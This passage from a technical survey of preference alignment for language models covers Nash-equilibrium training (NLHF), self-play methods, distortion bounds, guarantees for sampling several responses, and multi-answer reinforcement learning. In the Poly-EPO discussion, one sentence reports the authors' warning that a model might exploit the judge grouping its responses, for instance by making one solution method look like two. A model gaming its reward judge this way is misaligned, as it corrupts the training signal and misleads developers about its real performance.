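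So the loop can clearly improve a small model, but it is less clear that the game causes the improvement. GPT-4o supplied example answers, scored the training data and judged the outcome, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data from the same source. Each result comes from a single run in 2024. Another small Llama model had already reached 44.7% on the public leaderboard with SimPO, a simpler method that uses no game, although with a different judge and opponent. Tsai and colleagues also tried two related methods, but both scored below the untrained model, so they drew no conclusions from the comparison.

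A judge model's scores also cannot measure how well a policy serves users who disagree. The guarantee of one half applies to a random user from a population, whereas the benchmark measures agreement with GPT-4o. Even on that measure, the final 8B model lost to GPT-4o more often than it won. In theory, the Nash policy could have matched any rival, but a small model cannot write everything a larger one can.

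### Other ways to play the game

Several methods keep the loop and change one part of it. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) samples several responses, estimates how often each beats the current policy, and raises or lowers the response's log probability in proportion to how far that rate is above or below one half. Good estimates take many comparisons. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) avoids estimating win rates by using a loss that needs only pairs with a winner and a loser, and it keeps pulling the model towards the starting model. INPO reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a Llama 3 8B model, without help from a proprietary model. This figure is hard to compare with the 45.3% above, because Tsai and colleagues did not use the benchmark's default judge and opponent.

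A pull towards a fixed reference model stops the circling, but it also shifts the game's solution towards that model. COMAL solves the game with this pull, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats the process. In theory, the latest model then converges to the solution of the original game, so no averaging is needed.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training against a single opponent can make a model oscillate and explore too little. Its method, MNPO, uses a game with n players in which each policy tries to do well on average against the other n − 1. An update multiplies the geometric average of the opponents' probabilities for a response by an exponential of the response's average win rate against them. In practice, the opponents can be earlier versions of the same model. Wu and colleagues report that MNPO does better than two-player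 methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

Adding players does not give the user more responses, though. Cai and Zheng point out that the ordinary NLHF policy already solves the game in which each player maximises an average of win rates. If every opponent plays it, no player can win more than half of the comparisons with any of them, so no player's average can exceed one half. Wu and colleagues also write down a comparison of one response with a whole group at once, but their update averages separate comparisons. The improvement on benchmarks may come from using different opponents, which changes the game to one the theory does not cover.

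### When the policy returns more than one response

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without exact ties, NLHF's Nash policy always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise mixes at least three responses. A cycle among three responses does not guarantee mixing, because a fourth may beat all three.

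Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of users with each ranking at random and found a cycle about 6% of the time. The other 94% or so of these populations have a Condorcet winner, and NLHF returns only that response.

With many responses, the picture is reversed. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed number of people, m, who each rank n responses. The rankings can be completely random or follow the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and people fill the places of their ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. As long as the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, like

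n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three people this is n^(−1/2), for five it is n^(−2/3), and for any even number it is n^(−1). With three people, a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner roughly ten times rarer. Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF will usually mix responses and so preserve minority preferences, whereas fully optimised RLHF tends to settle on one response.

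This conclusion depends heavily on the panel being small. Under the Luce model, pairwise choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a random person is more likely than not to prefer the response with the larger weight. If one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner in the population the panel comes from. A handful of people ranking a huge number of responses will disagree with that population on many pairs by chance. The mixing that the theorem predicts here comes from this sampling noise, and a policy trained on the true preferences of the whole population would return a single response. Populations with real majority cycles are different, but how common they are among users of language models is a separate question.

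Noise can also change which response the policy returns. If 51% of a sample prefer A to B, the Nash policy always returns A, and if another sample shows 49%, it always returns B. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this a fragile consensus. In their version of the game, the opponent may also change the estimated preferences within a set limit, and the policy must do as well as possible in the worst case. On a summarisation task, outside judge models preferred this policy's summaries to those of a standard NLHF method in five of six configurations.

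The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps some probability on other responses, though Liu and colleagues assume that this penalty is close to zero. Training still strongly favours a single response when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 60/40 population from the first section, the Nash policy without a penalty always returns A. This response wins 60% of comparisons with B, but the 40% of users who prefer B never get what they want. Drawing from this policy several times would not help them, as the next section explains.

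### How much users care

A win rate gives equal weight to a user who slightly prefers a response and one who badly needs it. Suppose 10% of users get a benefit of 1 from response x and nothing from y, while the other 90% get a benefit of 0.045 from y and nothing from x. The average benefit is 0.1 for x and about 0.04 for y. But if everybody votes for the response they prefer, y wins by 90% to 10%.

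Comparisons can carry some information about how strongly people feel if those who care little choose almost at random. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user their own benefits u, between 0 and 1, and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each user separately. A user picks y over z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s × (u(y) − u(z))))

where s measures how consistently people choose the response that benefits them more. With s at 5, the 90% in the example pick y only about 56% of the time, while the 10% pick x more than 99% of the time. Response y now wins by just 50.1% to 49.9%. NLHF still returns y every time, and gives users about 40% of the average benefit they would get from x.

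A method's distortion is the highest average benefit that any single-output policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the method's own policy achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

in some populations, and that NLHF reaches this limit exactly when there is enough data.

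| s | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More consistent choices make the problem worse, because they reveal less about how much people care. The example above has a ratio of about 2.5, which is close to the worst case for s = 5. No cleverer analysis of the comparisons could avoid this loss, since a different population with a 50.1% majority for y might be better off with y.

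Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short version of the proof that NLHF does no worse than this. Take a user who would get a benefit of u from the Nash policy's response and v from the best policy's response. The user's chance of preferring the first response, minus the chance of preferring the second, is at most

(s/2) × u − t × v

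where t = (1 − exp(−s)) / (1 + exp(−s)). Averaged over users and responses, the difference between the two chances cannot be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half of the comparisons with any rival. So t times the best policy's average benefit is at most s/2 times the Nash policy's average benefit. Dividing one by the other gives the formula for the distortion.

RLHF and DPO have higher distortion than NLHF in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. Without a limit on how far the new policy may move from the starting model, their distortion is at least about s, or roughly twice that of NLHF when s is large. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in s. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, it can exceed any bound that depends on s alone. NLHF keeps the same guarantee in all these cases, which is one of the better arguments for it.

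Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in 2026 with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the starting model would write. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly like s × B, where B bounds the logarithm of how much more or less likely a response is among those compared than from the starting model. If every response is equally likely in both, the distortion is at most a constant times s, which is as good as NLHF's up to that constant.

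This weakens the case against RLHF when developers collect comparisons of their own model's responses. Many public datasets, however, contain responses from other models. The responses in UltraFeedback, for instance, come from seventeen models, so a developer who trains another model on them should expect some mismatch. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the resulting loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

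Distortion also sets a fairly low standard, because it compares a method with the best policy that treats all users alike. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type gets a benefit of 1 from a different response and 0 from the other. Any policy that returns one response without information about the user's type has an average benefit of one half, and therefore a distortion of 1. A policy that uses each user's type to choose the response can achieve an average benefit of 1. So can a policy that returns both responses, provided that users pick the one they value.

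## A middle position: one response at a time, trained for repeated sampling

A model can also return several responses by sampling each one separately, which avoids the practical problems of training a policy to choose whole sets. But developers would still have to train the policy for the number of draws, k, because a policy that is ideal for one draw may gain nothing from a second.

Suppose 51% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. NLHF then returns A every time, so a user who draws a hundred responses gets a hundred copies of A. Against a rival that returns B, this policy wins 51% of comparisons, however many responses the user draws. Cai and Zheng use populations like this to prove that no number of draws from the NLHF policy can guarantee a win rate above one half by any fixed margin.

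Drawing more samples does help when the NLHF policy mixes responses. For the three-user cycle, NLHF gives all three responses equal probability, which is also the best policy for repeated sampling because the cycle is symmetric across the three responses.

Cai and Zheng call their goal asymptotic universal alignment, or U-alignment. A family of policies, one for each k, achieves it if k draws from the k-th policy beat any single-output rival in a share of comparisons that approaches 1 as k grows. This is a weak requirement. Even a policy that picks uniformly among all possible texts meets it, though the number of draws it needs is comparable to the number of texts. The important property is therefore how quickly the win rate rises. Cai and Zheng prove that independent draws can reach a win rate of k/(k + 1), the most that even jointly chosen sets can guarantee.

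### A game with k + 1 players

The policy comes from a game in which k + 1 players each choose a policy that produces one response to the prompt. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers their response to all k others. With k = 1, this is the NLHF game.

Standard results in game theory show that a symmetric game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, p. The k + 1 responses then come from the same distribution, so each player's payoff is at most 1/(k + 1), by the symmetry used in the copying argument for chosen sets.

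Now let one player switch to some other policy q. In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so

P(a draw from q beats all k draws from p) ≤ 1/(k + 1)

In all other cases the k draws from p win or tie. If ties count as wins for the draws, their win rate against any single-output policy q is therefore at least k/(k + 1). The proof works for fixed rankings, for Plackett–Luce users and for populations that mix several types of user.

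Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) had independently proved the same result for rankings in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, while looking for better voting rules. Cai and Zheng learned of it only after the conference version of their own paper. Charikar and colleagues use the minimax theorem, as in the proof for jointly chosen sets, but they need one more step because the theorem gives the developer a random choice among several policies, and all k draws come from the policy the developer picked. If one policy always returns A and the other always returns B, the user gets k copies of the same response.

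The extra step is to average those policies into one. In this example, the average returns A and B half the time each, so two draws include both responses half the time. Averaging never lowers the win rate. If one draw satisfies a user with probability x, then k draws do so with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k, which rises more slowly as x increases. Two draws satisfy the user 75% of the time if x is always one half, but only 50% of the time if x is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

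Wu and colleagues' MNPO, by contrast, averages each player's pairwise win rates. In the 60/40 population from the first section, where the majority prefers A, suppose that two of three players always return A. The third player's average win rate is then 40% if it returns B and 50% if it returns A, so returning B gives it no advantage.

When the third player has to beat both others at once, returning A gives the user three identical responses. If the user picks among them at random, the third player wins a third of the time. Returning B still wins 40% of the time, so B is now the better choice. With k opponents that all return A, returning B is better once more than 1/(k + 1) of users prefer it. If only 10% of users prefer B, k must be at least ten.

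### Two draws for the 60/40 population

For k = 2, the example of the 60/40 population is simple enough to work out in full. The table gives the win rate of each possible pair, assuming users pick at random among tied copies of the same response.

| Pair returned | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 66.7% | 60% |
| A and B | 70% | 80% |
| B and B | 40% | 66.7% |

When users choose between the mixed pair and A, the 40% who prefer B all choose the pair. The 60% who prefer A find A in both options, so they choose the pair half the time, which adds 30% for a total of 70%. When the alternative is B, all of the 60% who prefer A choose the pair, as do half of the 40% who prefer B, for a total of 80%.

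If a policy always returns A, the user gets two copies, and the guarantee is 60% because the rival can return B. A policy that returns A 80% of the time produces two copies of A in 64% of cases, one of each in 32%, and two copies of B in 4%. Its win rates are

against A: 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 2/3

against B: 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 2/3 = 2/3

A rival that mixes A and B gets the same result, so this policy guarantees exactly 2/3. No other single-output policy can guarantee more, because a rival using the same policy would win one comparison in three. Deliberately returning one A and one B guarantees 70%.

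So most of the improvement here comes from training the policy for two draws, and choosing the pair jointly adds only 3.3 percentage points. Joint choice can add more. Charikar and colleagues consider a long cycle, built like the six-user cycle from an earlier section, and a policy that returns a random pair of responses from opposite sides of it. The only users who prefer a rival response to both are those whose favourites lie between the rival and the returned response before it, on average a quarter of all users. The pair therefore wins about 75% of comparisons, while two independent draws can guarantee only 67%.

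### How much depends on ties

Part of the gain from sampling more responses comes from duplicate responses, which win more of the ties without giving users anything new.

Splitting every tie equally between the two sides, however many copies each holds, removes this effect. In the 60/40 population, the best single-output policy then guarantees 50% with one draw, 58% with two and 68% with five. Returning one A and one B still guarantees 70%. Under this rule, a second independent draw adds 8 percentage points to the single-draw guarantee, less than half of the 20 points gained by returning a chosen pair.

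Counting ties as wins for the set changes the best policy as well as the score. Let p be the probability that the policy returns A. A rival that returns B wins only if both draws are A and the user prefers B, which happens with probability 0.4p². A rival that returns A wins with probability 0.6(1 − p)². The guarantee is highest when these probabilities are equal, at p of about 55%. Each rival then wins about 12% of comparisons, so the policy guarantees about 88%. Always returning A would guarantee 60%, and returning one of each would guarantee 100%.

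The table compares the best single-output policies under the two rules that Cai and Zheng use.

| k | Random pick among tied copies: share of A | Guarantee | Ties count for the set: share of A | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50.0% | 60% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 66.7% | 55% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 68% | 75.0% | 53% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 62% | 83.3% | 52% | 98.5% |

The first row matters for the argument against NLHF. If ties counted for the first player, the two-player solution would return A only 60% of the time, and extra draws would help. Cai and Zheng write the NLHF game this way, but their limit on repeated sampling holds only if ties are split evenly. An even split is the usual convention, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) states it explicitly, so the limit applies to NLHF as researchers normally define it.

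As k grows, the share of A under the first rule approaches 60%, the share of users who prefer it. Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version for any population of rankings. Their policy gives each response a probability of at least the share of users who like it best, minus an amount that shrinks roughly like √(log k / k). Under the second rule, the share of A approaches 50%, because the only requirement is that neither response is missing.

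The k/(k + 1) guarantee can be easy to meet when ties count for the set. If two thirds of users prefer A, a policy that always returns A meets it for k = 2, even though it ignores everyone else. The equilibrium policy returns A about 59% of the time and guarantees 89%. However, the equilibrium has to be the symmetric one. Cai and Zheng give an example with three players and a population that unanimously prefers A. Two players return A, one returns B, and none of them can gain by switching. Using one model for all the players avoids such a mixture.

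### When the user sees only one response

A company may want to show three responses on a website but have room for only one in a voice assistant. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy which guarantees a win rate of k/(k + 1) with k draws still guarantees at least ℓ/(k + 1) with a smaller number of draws, ℓ. This is because each draw adds no more to the win rate than the one before, so the first ℓ draws supply at least ℓ/k of the total.

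With a single draw, the guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1). For a policy trained for five draws, this is 17%, compared with 50% for NLHF. But 17% is a lower bound, and the actual win rate may be much higher. In the 60/40 population, the policy trained for two draws returns A 80% of the time. If the user sees one response, it wins

against A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 48%

against B: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58%

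It therefore guarantees 48%, well above the bound of 33% and only two points below NLHF.

The loss is larger when users have different favourites but agree on a compromise. Suppose three equally large groups each have a different favourite, and everyone ranks the same compromise second and the other groups' favourites below it, in either order. NLHF always returns the compromise, which two thirds of users prefer to any one favourite.

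With four draws, a policy can meet the 80% guarantee by returning each favourite a third of the time and never the compromise. A rival that returns the compromise then wins only if the user's favourite is missing from all four draws, which happens (2/3)^4, or 19.8%, of the time. If the user sees only one draw, the same rival wins two thirds of the time, leaving the policy with a win rate of 33%. This is above the lower bound of 20% but far below what NLHF guarantees.

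Showing more responses than the policy was trained for is safer, because the win rate cannot fall, but it may rise less than it would with a policy trained for that number. In the 60/40 population, five draws from the policy that returns A 80% of the time guarantee a win rate of about 75%, if users pick at random among tied copies. A policy trained for five draws guarantees 83%.

A developer may not need a separate model for each number of responses, k. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so in principle the prompt could include k. One model could then learn to give varied answers when users will see five and a compromise when they will see one.

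### Rivals that also return several responses

So far the rival has returned one response, but a competing product could offer its users a choice too. Suppose it draws ℓ responses independently from a policy of its own. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitable single-output policy, sampled k times, then guarantees a win rate of

k/(k + ℓ)

With five draws against two, this is 71%, and with equal numbers it is 50%.

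The proof again combines the minimax theorem with the copying argument, which here gives the first side k of the k + ℓ equally likely picks. The minimax theorem applies because the win rate is concave in the first policy and convex in the second, so neither side can gain by choosing at random among several policies. No higher guarantee is possible, because Plackett–Luce users who find all responses equally appealing choose each side in proportion to the number of responses it offers.

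A rival that chooses its responses together can be harder to beat. For this case, Cai and Zheng use the policy from the (k + 1)-player game. Any single response beats all k draws from it for at most 1/(k + 1) of users, so ℓ responses together can do so for at most ℓ/(k + 1). The guarantee is therefore

(k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1)

as long as ℓ is no larger than k + 1. Five draws guarantee 67% against any pair, but only 17% against any set of five. To guarantee half of the comparisons against a pair, the policy needs three draws.

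Adding up the ℓ separate chances can overstate the loss, since it counts a user more than once if they prefer several of the rival's responses. The best possible guarantee against chosen sets is unknown, but it lies between this formula and k/(k + ℓ). For five draws against a set of five, that is between 17% and 50%.

In the 60/40 population, two draws from the policy that returns A 80% of the time win about 43% of comparisons against a rival that always offers one A and one B, if ties between identical responses are broken at random. That is better than the guaranteed 33%, but a rival that can choose its pair deliberately still has a clear advantage.

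### Training by self-play

The policy that works best against ℓ independent draws comes from a game between two sides with different numbers of responses. Cai and Zheng show that this game needs only one model, whereas jointly chosen sets need two. If both sides start from the same policy, their combined win rate is fixed, and any small change that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount, so matching updates keep the two policies identical throughout training.

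The training algorithm builds on COMAL, which the previous section described. For each prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. The current model writes a batch of responses.
2. Each response gets a score. To calculate it, the algorithm puts the response in a group with k − 1 others from the batch and estimates how often this group beats ℓ further responses.
3. The model's probabilities shift towards responses with higher scores, subject to the pull towards the reference model.
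4. After several rounds of this, the current model becomes the new reference.

The scoring step preserves variety. Suppose a model trained for the 60/40 population returns A 95% of the time, with k = 2 and ℓ = 1. When one response in a group is scored, the other is nearly always A. Adding another A gives the group a win rate of 66.5%, and adding a B gives it 69.0%, so training makes B more likely. Once the model returns A 80% of the time, the two scores are equal and the updates favour neither response. In the NLHF game, with k = 1, a model that returned A 95% of the time would score 50.5% for A and 40.5% for B, so training would eliminate B.

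In one of their three convergence results, Cai and Zheng show that if the policy stops changing under simple gradient updates in the (k + 1)-player game, it has reached a symmetric equilibrium. They do not show that the policy will stop changing.

Another result applies to no-regret methods, which ensure that a player's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The developer keeps the policies from all T rounds, picks one at random for each user and draws all k responses from it. The win rate then falls short of k/(k + 1) by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. Ignoring constants, getting within one percentage point would take on the order of 10,000 rounds, and the developer would have to store the model from each round.

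The version based on COMAL avoids the storage problem. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) prove that the latest policy itself converges in the NLHF game, and Cai and Zheng extend this to k responses against ℓ. But this result doesn't establish how long the whole process takes.

It also assumes that the starting model can produce exactly the same set of responses as some equilibrium policy. Language models do not strictly meet this condition, because they give every text at least a tiny probability, while an equilibrium policy gives none to text that all users reject. In practice, good responses that the starting model almost never writes may be the more serious problem. If a response never appears in a batch, the algorithm gets no data showing that a minority of users would like it.

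### What remains untested

Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models, and none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They think training for moderate k is practical because existing self-play software would mainly need a new payoff and some extra samples. The payoff may be harder to obtain than they suggest.

To score a group, the algorithm must estimate which of k + ℓ responses users with different tastes would each like best. A single reward model cannot represent those different tastes. It would give its highest-rated response the best score in every group, so the model would learn to produce only that response, even though the game has k + 1 players. Anonymous pairwise comparisons are not enough either, so a developer would need users' choices from larger groups of responses, or several preference models that represent different kinds of user.

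Experiments on related methods offer only indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues trained two models with COMAL and compared them with models trained using each of the other methods they tested. Llama 3 8B Instruct won at least 60.2% of comparisons against each alternative, and Qwen2.5 7B won at least 56.8%. Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with MNPO and raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, to 52.3%, compared with 48.0% for INPO. Both experiments suggest that self-play can improve a real model, but they compare one response with one other, so they don't test whether a second draw would satisfy users whom the first did not.

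Hosseini and colleagues tried a method called Best-of-Nash, which avoids the computation of fine-tuning by leaving the model's parameters unchanged. It draws a pool of candidate responses, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and solves the two-player game for that pool. It then samples one response using the resulting probabilities. On a summarisation dataset, Best-of-Nash matched the win rate of fine-tuned models.

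A similar experiment could test repeated sampling before anyone trains a model for it. Researchers could have a varied group of people fully rank a small pool of responses, compute the best probability for each response when a user draws three times, and compare the results with NLHF on people who did not rank the responses. This would show how much users gain when the probabilities are right, but not whether a language model can learn and keep those probabilities.

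## Training a model to write a whole set of answers at once

Cai and Zheng favour independent draws partly because a policy over whole sets has m^k possible outputs, which they consider impractical to train. But Puri, Damani and colleagues (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026) trained one by having an 8-billion-parameter model write three answers one after another in a single text. The earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them, and the reward depends on the whole list. Existing training software needs little more than a new prompt and a new reward.

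### Rewarding a list

The method, Multi-Answer RL, extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores an answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The prompt asks for exactly K different answers after one stretch of reasoning, and the reward is the number of correct ones. With this rule alone, the model could get the full reward by writing one correct answer K times, so a format reward is added that gives the whole list zero if any two answers match.

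For each prompt, the model writes 32 lists of answers. The training algorithm, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes lists that scored above the average of the 32 more likely and the others less likely. It gives every token in a list the same credit, so it doesn't need a measure of how much each answer contributed. This is crude, but over many lists, training should favor the answers that tend to raise the score.

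A second version also asks for a confidence q between 0 and 1 for each answer and subtracts a penalty:

reward = number correct − average of (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by giving its true chance of being right.

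Puri and colleagues include the case of a 61-year-old man with chest pain, fever and a cough that brings up blood. The model listed pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20. The reference list of nine plausible diagnoses includes pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The model therefore gets 2 for its correct diagnoses, minus a penalty of (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 = 0.42, for a reward of 1.58. Confidences of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 would have earned 1.99. The model's three confidences add up to 1, as though only one diagnosis could be right, although the reference list contains several.

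### Three answers against three samples

The experiments start from Qwen3-8B and compare lists of three answers with three independent samples from a model trained to give one answer. The diagnosis task asks for conditions that fit a patient's symptoms. The ambiguous questions each have one correct answer, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. The coding tasks are short functions with tests. The table gives results for the version without confidences, and its middle rows show results for the single-answer model when it is only prompted to write a list.

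| Task | Method | Average correct | Tokens | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer model, three samples | 0.62 | 1,191 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis | Single-answer model, asked for a list | 0.67 | 695 | 0.42 |
| Diagnosis | Trained to write lists | 0.79 | 677 | 0.42 |
| Ambiguous questions | Single-answer model, three samples | 0.17 | 1,466 | 0.19 |
| Ambiguous questions | Single-answer model, asked for a list | 0.23 | 551 | 0.17 |
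| Ambiguous questions | Trained to write lists | 0.27 | 544 | 0.19 |
| Coding | Single-answer model, three samples | 0.98 | 512 | 0.29 |
| Coding | Single-answer model, asked for a list | 0.95 | 695 | 0.35 |
| Coding | Trained to write lists | 1.35 | 235 | 0.49 |

For the independent samples, "first answer" means one of the three answers, picked at random. The paper's formula defines "average correct" as a share, which cannot exceed 1, but the coding scores do, so that column is safer for comparing methods than for judging absolute performance.

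On diagnosis, asking for a list was enough to cause almost all of the reduction in tokens and all of the loss in first-answer accuracy. So the loss seems to come from writing lists at all, and training then added correct answers without further loss. The version with confidences shows a similar trade-off. The average number of correct answers rose from 0.65 to 0.77, while first-answer accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43.

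Coding is the only task where the first answer improved, and the baseline, a model trained for single answers, looks weak on it. That model got 29% right, while the untrained model got 34% of its first answers right when asked for a list. The measure of variety is also lenient on this task, since it counts two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In one example, two of the three programs counted as different convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in how they arrange the intermediate variables.

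The model that wrote lists gave more varied diagnoses. When each model gave 30 answers, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses on average, while 30 independent samples from the other model contained about four. As the list grew from two answers to five, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 78% to 62%, but the number of correct diagnoses per list rose from about 1.6 to 3.1.

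The list still takes longer to arrive than parallel samples would, at 677 tokens in sequence on diagnosis against about 400 for each sample.

Training with the penalty made the confidences more accurate on diagnosis. The gap between the stated chance that a list contained a correct answer and the actual rate fell from 0.13 to 0.02. On the ambiguous questions, the confidences stayed far too high. The model kept making them add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer.

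### Training for at least one success

When a question has only one correct answer, a list of different answers scores 1 if it contains that answer and 0 otherwise. The average over questions is then a form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Other researchers had already trained models on pass@k with independent samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits the idea to Tang and colleagues, in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Walder and Karkhanis then extended the idea to graded rewards in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025).

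If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a small rise in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. With k = 5, this factor is about 3.3 for a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.0005 for one it gets right 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

This can make single attempts worse, as Walder and Karkhanis found in code generation. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why. On any one question, training for one attempt and training for k attempts push the model in the same direction. But all questions share the same parameters, so an update that helps with a hard question can hurt on an easier one. Because pass@k gives hard questions more weight, training for it can lower the average success rate for single attempts while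 raising it for k attempts.

A similar trade-off appeared in the 60/40 population, but across users instead of questions. The policy trained for two draws does slightly worse than NLHF when the user sees only one.

### Answers with different strengths

The reward in Multi-Answer RL adds up the correct answers, and a sum would work badly for matters of taste. Suppose the reward for a response is the share of users in the 60/40 population who like it, and the model can word A in several ways. Three wordings of A would earn 0.6 each, or 1.8 in total, while two wordings of A and one B would earn 1.6. A ban on duplicates wouldn't help, because the wordings differ. If each user instead judged the list by the response they like best, the list with only A would score 0.6 and the list with both A and B would score 1.0.

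In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) observed a related training problem. They used the multi-answer format on tasks where an answer can be good in several respects, and combined those respects into an overall score with one fixed formula. On three of four tasks, the answers in a list either stopped growing more different in their strengths or stayed more alike than with their own method, because the fixed score pulled every answer towards the same optimum.

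Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) keeps the separate scores. In coding, for example, each test gives one score. The algorithm draws 100 random sets of weights, finds the best answer in the list under each, and averages the results:

R(S) = average over w of the highest w₁r₁(y) + … + w_d r_d(y) among the answers y in S

Here r₁ to r_d are the separate scores, and w₁ to w_d are weights that add up to 1. Each set of weights can represent an imaginary user with particular priorities, who picks the answer that best fits those priorities.

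Suppose answers get one score for brevity and one for detail. A short answer scores (1, 0) and a long one (0, 1). Two short answers earn 0.5 on average over all weights, but one of each earns 0.75. Adding a medium answer that scores (0.49, 0.49) doesn't raise the pair's score, because for any set of weights, either the short or the long answer scores higher. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give these scores as an example of what their method misses. Some users may dislike both extremes and want the medium answer, but no weighted sum of the two scores can represent that preference.

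The tests used small Qwen models that wrote lists of three answers. One task was a set of mazes in which no route could collect both gold and diamonds within the step limit. The model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 0.432 on the best of three attempts and the same on the best of thirty, while the model trained with VPO rose from 0.512 to 0.593. The untrained model scored only 0.341 with three attempts but 0.714 with thirty, higher than any trained model.

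On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, VPO scored 0.832 with thirty attempts, compared with 0.728 for GRPO and 0.633 for lists trained on a fixed score. Max@k, which trains independent samples for the best result among several, scored 0.802. With three attempts, it scored slightly higher than VPO (0.757 to 0.742), and on a tool-use task the two were practically equal with thirty attempts. Much of the benefit therefore seems available without writing the answers together, as long as the model is trained to do well across several attempts. Each method was trained only once per task, so small differences mean little.

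A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 279 competition problems. GRPO solved more of them with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO also did better on 32 very hard problems when a search program spent 200 rounds improving the models' code.

### Rewarding independent samples together

Set reinforcement learning also rewards responses jointly, but the model samples them separately, so the method trains a policy that produces one response per sample and is meant to be sampled repeatedly. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid et al., 2026) made the approach practical for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses, and the algorithm forms smaller sets from the pool and scores each set. A response becomes more likely if the sets that contain it score above average.

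Poly-EPO scores a set of responses by multiplying its average reward by its variety. A second language model groups the responses by solution method, and a set's variety is the number of groups represented in it divided by the number of responses.

Suppose a pool has four responses. Three are correct and use the same method, and the fourth uses another method and is wrong. Among the possible sets of three, the one without the fourth response scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, and each of the three that include it scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. Training therefore makes the wrong response more likely and the three correct ones slightly less likely.

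Training on whole sets can deliberately reward a wrong response, because a promising method may fail at first and succeed later in training. Pass@k never rewards a wrong response. In mathematics, a proof checker can discard the failures afterwards, but a user who gets three answers to a medical question has no such checker.

Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on new problems. Models trained with GRPO, with or without a separate bonus for variety, did worse than the untrained model when given about 32 or more attempts. In two artificial tasks with unlimited ways to reach a correct answer, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many of those ways as GRPO did. Orney and colleagues warn that a model might learn to exploit the judge that sorts the responses, for example by making one method look like two.

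*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), a later method from largely the same group, applies the idea to a single final response. The model samples several solutions, reads them and writes one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. SPIRAL scored up to 15% higher than GRPO in mathematics. A user would still receive only one response, so the method does little for people who want different ones.

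### From correct answers to tastes

A program can check the answers to nearly all these tasks. When users disagree about the best tone for a condolence letter, there is no correct answer to check against, so the reward would have to come from the users' preferences.

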